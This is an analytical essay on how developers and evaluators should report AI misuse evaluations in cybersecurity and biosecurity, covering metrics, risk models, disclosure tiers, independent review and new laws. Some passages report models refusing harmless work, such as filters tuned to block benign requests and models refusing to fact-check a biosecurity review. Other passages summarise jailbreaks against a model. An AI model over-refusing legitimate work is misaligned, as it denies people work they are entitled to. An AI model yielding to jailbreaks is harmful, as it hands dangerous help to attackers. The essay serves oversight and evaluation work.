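In a hypothetical test, Heron 3 attacks five simulated networks, each of which takes 20 steps to control completely. It gets ten attempts at each network, and the evaluators stop any attempt whose cost reaches $40.

| Network | Successful attempts | Average steps completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 19 | $180 |
| B | 1 of 10 | 16 | $390 |
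| C | 0 of 10 | 15 | $400 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 12 | $400 |
| E | 0 of 10 | 8 | $400 |

The developer could accurately report that the model solved two of the five networks, that it completed 70% of the steps on average, or that each success cost $177. Irregular proposed the last measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

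The number of networks solved is the most useful figure for a release decision. If the developer had set a rule-out threshold of no networks solved in ten attempts at each, Heron 3 would exceed it, and the developer could not justify releasing the model by claiming that it lacks the capability.

Average steps completed can't support that decision, because a model that stops at step 15 has not taken control of the network. It might already have reached valuable data, though, so the report should identify any earlier step at which serious harm would be possible. The average is more useful for planning. Heron 3 gets three-quarters of the way through network C, so its successor may well finish. The developer should start building harder networks and stronger safeguards before it trains that successor.

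Cost per success helps show who could afford an attack and how many they could make. It is useful for setting spending limits and deciding which accounts to monitor, but only if the report gives it for each network. A success costs $20 on network A and $390 on network B, so the overall figure of $177 describes neither. A $100 limit on unverified accounts would stop almost no attacks on networks like A but most attacks on networks like B, at least until attackers opened more accounts.

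Reporting the median cost of a successful run instead would leave out the money spent on failed runs. On B, the one successful run cost $30, and the other $360 went on failures. The choice of measure matters less on Zero Energy, where every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded.

Cost per success also depends on the spending limit. If the limit is too low, almost no attempt succeeds, and if it is too high, the evaluators pay for hopeless attempts to continue. UK AISI therefore suggests calculating cost per success at several limits and finding the lowest value, which is also the best estimate of what a sensible attacker would spend.

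### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's report of February 2026 is the main statement of how the industry approaches these tests. It draws on discussions among experts from the Forum's members, the developers whose models the tests are meant to assess. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes collaboration with outside specialists as well. The report is good evidence of what developers do and agree on, but weaker evidence that these practices are sufficient.

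The Forum wants developers' threat models to state what tools, skills and money an attacker needs, as well as the steps of the attack and its bottlenecks. The threat models should also state which weaknesses and intentions are outside their scope. Developers should then write specific scenarios and consider linking each one to a test, which would help readers of a cyber report see which scenarios had no test.

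The Forum describes testing a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. It advises against relying on one test to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, but acknowledges that nobody knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. Its strong indicators are helping to plan attacks, finding previously unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining further access within a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. For each indicator, the model has to do significantly better than other available resources, so a report needs to include that comparison.

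Comparing developers will be difficult. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited, but only two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, appear in more than one company's reports. SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software repair, so it is only indirect evidence of a model's ability to carry out attacks.

The two thresholds that most members share need different evidence. Researchers need a cyber range to test whether a model can complete an attack alone, and an uplift study to test whether it significantly helps people with little expertise. Some developers specify these people more clearly than others. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", for example somebody with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, so researchers would know whom to recruit.

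Whether a model meets that second threshold depends largely on what counts as a well-defended, or "hardened", target. UK AISI concluded that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the Critical level, which includes new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Both can be right, because they tested different targets. The Forum notes that there is little agreement on what good security practice means here. Until there is, a report should list the protections each target had instead of relying on the word "hardened".

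Vague terms such as "significant" uplift also leave the decision with the developer. The Forum's members have a commercial reason not to define these terms quickly, since precise wording could force a member to restrict a product. Outside evaluators can publish the size of the effect without waiting for definitions, and let readers compare it with the developer's judgement.

### Measuring whether attackers or defenders gain

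Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine public organisations used leading models to search government code over one month. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 does not include staff time, which was probably the larger cost. Models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and each real finding still had to go through the normal repair process. Some of the findings were weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had protected against in other ways.

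Readers can't tell from a high score on finding flaws whether attackers or defenders gain. An attacker may need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to check each finding, write and test a repair, and install it on every affected machine. If a model doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws but doesn't speed up repairs, attackers probably benefit more. Defenders might benefit more if the model also writes and tests reliable repairs.

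To measure the balance, evaluators would have to vary both sides' access to the model. The table gives invented results for an experiment that measures how many attempted attacks succeed.

| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without the model | 20% | 10% |
| Attackers with the model | 45% | 25% |

Defenders do better with the model whether or not attackers have it. But if both sides get it, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 20% to 25%. If defenders get it first, the rate falls to 10% until attackers catch up, which would be an argument for giving defenders early access. An organisation too small to use the model would face the 45% rate once attackers had it, even if larger companies were better protected.

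The success rate isn't enough by itself, because a model may also make attacks more frequent. If cheap automation led to ten times as many attempts, successful attacks would rise even at the 10% rate. The Forum's members have not settled the related question of whether to count the combined effect of many novices or only the harm a single attacker could do.

Evaluators could not run this experiment on real companies, but they could approximate it on a cyber range with human or automated defenders. UK AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. A report on a model's defensive benefits should give the number of confirmed flaws and false alarms, the staff hours, and the time from discovering a flaw to installing the fix. Without that time, the claim that the model also helps defenders is plausible but unmeasured.

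### Adapting STREAM to cyber tests

McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to extend easily to cyberattacks, and they seem to be right about most of the standard, because all six categories are still useful. The table lists the changes that seem necessary.

| STREAM category | What carries over | What needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The actor, the capability and the thresholds | Add the kind of target, and replace the sample question with a description of one target |
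| Test construction, grading and scoring | The size of the test and how its authors checked it | Count targets and steps as well as questions; explain the automatic check for success and the search for forbidden shortcuts |
| Model elicitation | The version, safeguards and elicitation effort | Add starting access, hints and the money limit |
| Model performance | Averages, uncertainty and results under other conditions | Show results at several budgets, and separate variation between runs from variation between targets |
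| Baseline performance | Who the experts were, or why there were none | Give the time experts took, and mark which times are estimates |
| Results interpretation | The conclusion and what would have changed it | Add the defences that were missing and any measured benefit to defenders |

Many of the criteria for marking written answers would no longer apply, since software can usually check whether a model reached its goal. The criteria for human baselines would need more work. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and it has few measured times for those, so the human comparison is weakest on the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

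The sample question is the hardest to adapt. A biology question stays hazardous for years, so its writers have to permanently redact the details. A software flaw usually becomes much less dangerous once the software's owners fix it and customers install the fix. Irregular left out the technical details of flaws that GPT-6 Astra found because some might still be present in systems in use. Evaluators in that position could publish a general description with the first report, give the date they told the software's owners, and add a full example after the fix.

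## Stating what the results imply and which decisions they can inform

Model reports often treat four claims as one: the model scored well, it has a dangerous capability, people gain from that capability, and expected harm rises. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one. The table illustrates this with an invented model, Heron 3.

| Claim | What the developer might write | Further evidence needed |
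|---|---|---|
| The model scored well | "Heron 3 answered 58% of troubleshooting questions correctly" | A run record, a description of the test and a measure of uncertainty |
| The model has the capability | "It can work out why a virology experiment failed" | New questions, realistic tasks and a comparison with people who have the skill |
| People gain from it | "Novices with Heron 3 finish more laboratory work" | An uplift study whose participants and alternatives fit the threat model |
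| Expected harm rises | "Attacks become more likely or more deadly" | Estimates of how many people would try, what else would stop them and how much damage they would do |

In biology, the inference from the second claim to the third has already failed. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, novices in the Active Site trial had access to o3 and other leading models, but the trial found no significant effect of this access on whether they finished the core tasks.

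The third claim matters less for a cyberattack that a model can carry out alone, but the fourth still needs evidence about who would launch such attacks and how well their targets would defend themselves.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to review what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The notes behind the review also covered uplift trials and DNA synthesis screening, which is sensible because the risk depends on the barriers an attacker faces as much as on what a model knows. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that the public benchmarks they reported most often had all saturated quickly. Even the benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skill left out many real-world complications,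 so it was hard to tell what high scores meant for risk.

### GovAI's model of bioterrorism risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to bridge this gap with numerical estimates. The GovAI paper covers one threat, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, build a virus that causes an epidemic. It multiplies six parameters to estimate expected deaths per year. The table gives the baseline estimates, with separate figures where these differ between people with laboratory biology doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

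| Parameter | Baseline estimate | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Population and income data |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Uplift studies |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as screening and the police | 67%; 33%; 33% | Expert ratings of attack plans, tests of screening |
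| People who would try in a given year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Case studies, intelligence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Expert judgement of the virus |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Records of natural pandemics |

(The paper's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but its totals fit better if the figures are success rates.)

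An AI evaluation can inform the second, third and fifth rows. It can't measure how many people are qualified, how many want to cause an epidemic, or how many would die in one.

Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus and helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

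Multiplying the rounded estimates one change at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| Assumptions, added in order | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success also rises to 40% for people with doctorates and 1% for everyone else | 0.81% |
| Twice as many graduates and others attempt an attack | 1.4% |

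The totals differ from Righetti's because the paper takes medians from simulations that include the uncertainty in each estimate. An uplift study of science graduates would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Almost half of the increase comes from the assumption that more people would try. A developer that cites the 1% figure should state how much of the increase depends on this assumption and that no evaluation of a model can test it.

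The estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. There is no long history of similar attacks to check these figures against. The model is more useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about than for deciding how worried to be.

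It also helps in designing studies. Forecasters' answers imply that, without AI, 63% of successes among science graduates would come from people who kept trying for at least a year. Yet Righetti estimates that only about 8% of those who put in a month's effort would last that long. AI could therefore have a large effect by helping people succeed in the first three to six months, before they give up. An eight-week trial covers only the start of that period.

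### When another stage limits the risk

If the total is estimated by multiplying the average success rates of each stage, quadrupling one rate quadruples the total, however strong the other barriers are. But a second barrier can cancel most of this effect if it stops the people the model helps.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with a virus, of whom 50 are trained biologists and 950 are novices. Each person has to make the virus and obtain the materials without being caught. The model helps only the novices, and only with laboratory work.

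| Group | People | Succeed in the laboratory | Obtain the materials | Succeed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained biologists | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Novices without the model | 950 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Novices with the model | 950 | 11% | 1% | 1.0 |

The number of people who could make the virus rises from about 30 to about 125, which an uplift study would rightly report as a large effect. But successful attacks rise only 9%, from 10.1 to 11.0, because nearly all the newly capable novices fail to get the materials.

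That reassurance holds only while the second barrier works. If a later model raised the share of novices who obtained the materials to 20%, successful attacks would rise to about 31. The experts Righetti interviewed compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where removing one layer matters less if the others are strong, but removing two can multiply the risk. A report that relies on another barrier to call a model safe should name that barrier, give evidence that it works, and say who would notice if it stopped working.

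### The decisions a result can inform

The same result can be strong enough for one decision and too weak for another, partly because some decisions are easier to reverse.

A developer that releases a model through its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, so it can accept some uncertainty. If the model is weak, its failure on an easy test may be enough evidence to support release. If the model is capable, the developer needs evidence about the safeguards in the product it will release and about how much help with misuse the model adds to what people can already get.

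Choosing between safeguards requires knowing how much dangerous help each would block and how much legitimate work each would prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Refusals also hinder defenders. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in the biosecurity review, but nearly every model refused, and he finished the job by hand. SecureBio found that the safe biology questions cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics, which suggests that defining the boundary more clearly could reduce such refusals.

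A capability score is little help in deciding whether to give vetted users more access, because those users want the model for its capability. The decision requires evidence about the users: how the developer checks their identity and purpose, how the users protect their accounts, what they would achieve with the model, and who monitors them.

Publishing a model's weights requires the strongest evidence. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so they should test it both without safeguards and after further training on dangerous tasks. They should also allow for the better tools that other people will build around it.

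A government that is considering restricting a model needs to know whether the restriction would reduce harm. If attackers can get the same help from another model that stays available, the restriction will mostly inconvenience legitimate users. The government also needs an estimate of what defenders would lose.

Strengthening defences outside the model takes less evidence to justify. Righetti found in 2025 that official guidelines on DNA synthesis screening were not legally binding and that practice varied widely between companies. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI models can design DNA fragments that evade screening systems. This is a good reason to improve screening, even though it doesn't show that a novice could use the fragments to make a virus. Better screening would also stop attackers who use a different model or none at all.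 The companies need to know which kinds of order got through and which screening systems missed them, and evaluators can tell them privately.

### Studies that outlast release cycles

The best evidence about whether people gain from a model often arrives too late to inform the decision to release it. In February 2026, METR published five lessons from the Active Site trial, written by one of the people who ran it. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. The trial's laboratory work took eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models, and the whole project took four people more than a year.

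The post therefore proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps every six months. Developers would still run benchmarks on each model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. Several models could share a trial, because adding another model costs little once the researchers have recruited participants.

This would be a clear improvement, but it works only if developers can reverse a release or strengthen its safeguards, so it can't justify publishing weights in the meantime. It also depends on benchmarks that aren't yet saturated and can still measure progress between trials.

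Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, since the trial's $1.9 million cost falls between the estimated costs of SecureBio's virology test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The post identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as the main barrier. It also recommends starting pilot studies of expert teams now, because they will be harder to design than studies of novices.

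A trial can understate what a model makes possible. In this one, 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose failed experiments. People may later learn to use images this way, and other companies may build tools that make it easier. The post advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop. A report that relies on an old trial should state which models the trial tested and what new evidence relates its results to the current model.

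### What the conclusion should disclose

A conclusion combines evidence of different ages and quality, so readers need to see how the developer combined it. An invented conclusion for Heron 3 might read:

> We could not rule out that Heron 3 gives science graduates useful help with laboratory troubleshooting. We relied mainly on our 100-question benchmark, on which the model averaged 58%. That score is too close to our 60% threshold to be sure it is below it, and the released version is probably slightly better. We gave some weight to the red team's judgement and almost none to an older test that every recent model passes. Two of our seven reviewers wanted to restrict the model to vetted laboratories, while the other five thought the biology filters were sufficient. The reviewers had the final results for nine working days. We think there is a 70% chance that our next model will exceed 60%.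 Our conclusion about Heron 3 expires on 30 November 2026. We will retest sooner if we give the model new laboratory tools, change its filters, or learn of a way around them.

If the developer states how much weight it gave each source of evidence, readers can substitute their own weights. Someone who trusts the red team more than the benchmark can then work out how that affects the conclusion. The developer should also explain why it discounted any source, especially if that source gave the most worrying result.

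McCaslin and colleagues want a report to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. If it says only that "some reviewers had concerns", readers can't tell whether the reviewers objected to a detail or to the release. The report should say how many disagreed, what they would have done, and whether they worked for the developer. It doesn't need to name them, and anonymity may make employees more willing to object.

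Review time shows whether anybody had time to act on a bad result. STREAM asks how long the developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment. The useful measure is the time between reviewers receiving the final results for the version to be released and its deployment. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release, which left OpenAI little time to make and test another change.

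STREAM also asks for predictions about near-term performance. These give governments and screening companies time to prepare, and they let readers judge the developer later. Predictions are easy to check if they include a probability and a date, unlike "we expect continued progress", which is so vague that it can hardly be wrong. Forecasts can be too alarming, as the Active Site panel's was when it predicted a 15-point rise.

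STREAM's criteria don't include an expiry date for conclusions, though one would be easy to add. A conclusion can become false while the model's weights stay the same, because users find better prompts, developers add tools, or a barrier outside the model weakens. An expiry date makes the developer review the conclusion even if nobody has reported a problem, and retest triggers cover changes that can't wait until that date.

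### The evidence for the US restrictions of 2026

The US government's restrictions on two developers in June 2026 show how much of this can be missing when a government makes the decision. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards.

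On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter: its power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Those grounds concern the department's authority to act, not what the model could do or how officials had tested it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards.

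Most of the public detail came from Anthropic. It traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it listed, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Amazon did not confirm the testing to the Washington Examiner.

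Anthropic's comparison is the right kind of evidence for the third claim, that people gain. If a much weaker model can do the same work, an attacker gains little from the jailbreak. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the Amazon report, so it can't show what else the technique might have enabled. Anthropic also had an obvious stake in the result.

Other evidence was more worrying. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on 9 June that the team took only a few hours to build a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions. The team had also made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would work across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which could be true even if the team had made progress towards one. SiliconANGLE linked the order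 to the British work and Anthropic linked it to Amazon's, so the public could not be sure which finding had prompted it.

Officials gave two explanations for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks," according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. The company's conduct might justify an order, but it isn't evidence about the model. Neither explanation included a test result, a threshold or a comparison with other models.

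Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it rested on no formal testing or agreed thresholds. That may be too strong, since officials could have had classified results, and outsiders had no way to find out whether they did.

The reasons for lifting the controls on 30 June were also unclear. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, this finding doesn't explain why the controls were imposed or lifted. Fox Business reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

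OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a less dramatic version of the same process. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the government approved a broad launch in July. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the president has taken sole control over releases of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress, and also that the rules are secret.

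A government can publish a useful explanation without revealing sensitive details. It could name the version and safeguards tested, say whether weaker models could do the same thing, and state what the developer must change. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that would help. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical parameters, so that developers would know which capabilities concern the department.

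The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials set a threshold before or after they saw a model's results.

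## Deciding what goes to the public, to regulators and to outside reviewers

To check a misuse evaluation properly, an outsider would need the questions, the answer key, the prompts and any technique that got past the model's refusals. The same material could help an attacker. For example, the answer key to a test of virology troubleshooting is a list of expert corrections to failed experiments.

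An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spreads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also warns of attention hazards, where a report makes people aware of a kind of misuse they might not have considered. A report that names a model as unusually good at one dangerous step could have this effect, even if it doesn't explain how to do the step.

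Secrecy also has risks. If some answers are wrong or half the questions have little to do with the threat, nobody outside the company can discover this without seeing the questions. According to UK AISI, members of the international network of safety institutes recognised this conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny but left open what evaluators should share. They thought the conflict mattered less for harmless capabilities.

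### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum sorts information into three tiers by audience. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key suppliers. Tier 3 is for the few people who have to deal with the danger, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. A developer should share something more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

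The table applies these tiers to ten items from a report on Heron 3, the invented model from earlier sections.

| Item | Tier | What could change the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and field | 1: public | Worrying results may be a reason to keep the sub-field private |
| Model version tested | 1: public | The name stays private if it would point attackers to an exploitable model |
| Number of questions, format and scoring method | 1: public | Details that reveal a dangerous capability move to Tier 2 |
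| Sample question with the pathogen blanked out | 1: public | The original question belongs in Tier 2 or 3 |
| Participants' experience of biology and AI | 1: public | Worrying results may justify giving less detail |
| Average score, human baseline and limitations | 1: public | A score that exposes a weakness waits until the developer fixes it |
| Full threat model, with the pathogen and each step | 2: trusted networks | The most severe threats stay mostly in Tier 3 |
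| Scaffold and fine-tuning method | 2: trusted networks | The hours spent and the general approach can be public |
| Working jailbreak | 3: private | It can move after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months |
| All 100 questions and answers | 3: private | Other evaluators may get them through a trusted network |

Tier 1 includes most of what a reader needs to interpret a score. A developer would therefore find it hard, under the Forum's own rules, to cite hazards as a reason to omit the number of questions or the human baseline.

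The Forum's experts disagreed most openly about scaffolds and fine-tuning. Many wanted developers to publish these details, because readers need them to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. A reasonable compromise is to publish the hours spent, the tools used, and the size and type of any training data, but keep the data itself private. This would also provide most of the description of fine-tuning that McCaslin and colleagues want.

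The Forum is too cautious about uplift studies. It would keep their detailed methods within trusted networks or entirely private. The Active Site trial, which the Forum helped to fund, published its tasks, success criteria and changes of plan. Those details let outsiders see what the result ruled out. Publishing them probably helped attackers very little, because the researchers used a harmless virus.

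Tiers 2 and 3 also mix material that could help an attacker with material that is secret only because it is the company's property. Readers can't tell which kind was left out unless the report labels each omission.

The tier can also depend on the result, which is a harder problem. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, since describing the test is then less dangerous. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but it gives the public the least information about the most dangerous models. Withholding details can also reveal what it is meant to hide, because readers will notice if a developer that usually names its models stops doing so.

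Developers can reduce this problem by writing a disclosure plan before testing, including a short list of results that would justify departing from it. They can then show the withheld material to someone outside the company.

### How an attestation works

An attestation lets the public rely on an outsider's check of material that the public can't see. For Heron 3, it could work as follows:

1. The developer lists everything it has withheld and gives a reason for each item. The list includes the 100 questions, the full threat model and the record of attempts to defeat the safeguards.
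2. It gives an outside reviewer the complete files under a confidentiality agreement. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that would change if anyone altered them, so a later reviewer can confirm that they have the same material.
3. The reviewer checks the public claims against the files. For example, they recalculate the score from the logs and see whether the published sample question is typical.
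4. The reviewer publishes a signed statement of what they saw, what they checked, what they could not check, and whether the withheld material changes the conclusion.
5. The reviewer discloses who paid them, any other ties to the developer, and whether the developer could edit the statement.

An invented attestation might read:

> Over six days in late April, we read all 100 questions and answers, the full threat model and the logs of 500 attempts. The logs support the reported average of 58%. However, 11 questions have little to do with the threat model, and the average without them is 61%. We did not rerun the test, and we did not see the record of attempts to defeat the safeguards. The developer paid our usual daily fee, which did not depend on our findings. It read this statement in advance to look for confidential details and asked for no changes.

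This would matter to a release committee with a rule-out threshold of 60%, because Heron 3 scored above it on the questions that fit the threat. The committee would not have learned this from a statement that an expert had "reviewed the evaluation and found it sound".

An outside reviewer can't tell from the logs whether a better scaffold would have raised the score, and has to test the model to find out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and bring in missing expertise. It recommends them only "where appropriate", which gives developers considerable discretion to decide that they aren't needed.

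### What makes a reviewer independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 for this work. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes requirements in five areas: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

Under its own rules, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes no money for other assessments. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

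SecureBio also protects its tests from the companies it assesses. It keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, to itself. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout set, the shared ones may have leaked into its training data. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find. Developers get overall scores but no solutions, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. But they also can't spot faulty questions, which makes it more important for another outsider to check the answers.

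These rules deal with money better than with access. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it takes no payment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reduces this dependence after release. Developers that sign the Code must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. They can't retaliate against evaluators that follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

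Before release, signatories must generally have outside evaluators test the model and must give them enough time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 business days to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify when a fee creates financial dependence. An organisation that gets 2% of its income from one developer could easily manage without the contract, while one that gets 60% might have to dismiss staff if it lost the work.

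The EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, is trying to make the definition more precise. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants responded positively but also raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes its position as provisional.

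A scoring system should set a separate minimum for independence. Otherwise, an evaluator with excellent virologists and close ties to the developer could pass on its average score. But very strict criteria would leave few qualified evaluators, and the Code lets a developer proceed without one if an early search fails. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but this is a weak substitute for a test.

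Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. Evaluators would then depend less on any one client but would still depend on the industry, so it would matter a great deal who chose which ones to fund.

### What current law requires

The EU's Code offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign the Code must show compliance some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

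Three US states have passed laws that share much of their wording: *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report on risk assessments.

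| Rules | What the developer reports | Who receives it, and when | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report on the model, its tests, its safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | The AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
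| California SB 53 | A transparency report that summarises risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public, before or at deployment | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | The same summaries | The public, before or at deployment | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same summaries in machine-readable form, and an annual independent audit | The public, before or at deployment. A redacted audit report follows within 30 days of the developer receiving it | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |

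New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the same date, Illinois requires developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, but its safety framework and audit requirements start in 2028. All three states also require regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, by default every three months. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

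A developer acting in good faith can miss the EU deadline for the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if it immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. With some exceptions, it must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

The next table compares these texts with four facts that readers need in order to use a result.

| Fact | EU Model Report | Public reports under the three state laws |
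|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required. Developers describe each version on the market and compare scores across versions | Partly required. They give the release date and report again after a substantial change, but needn't identify the version tested |
| Test conditions | Required. They explain how they ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities | Not required |
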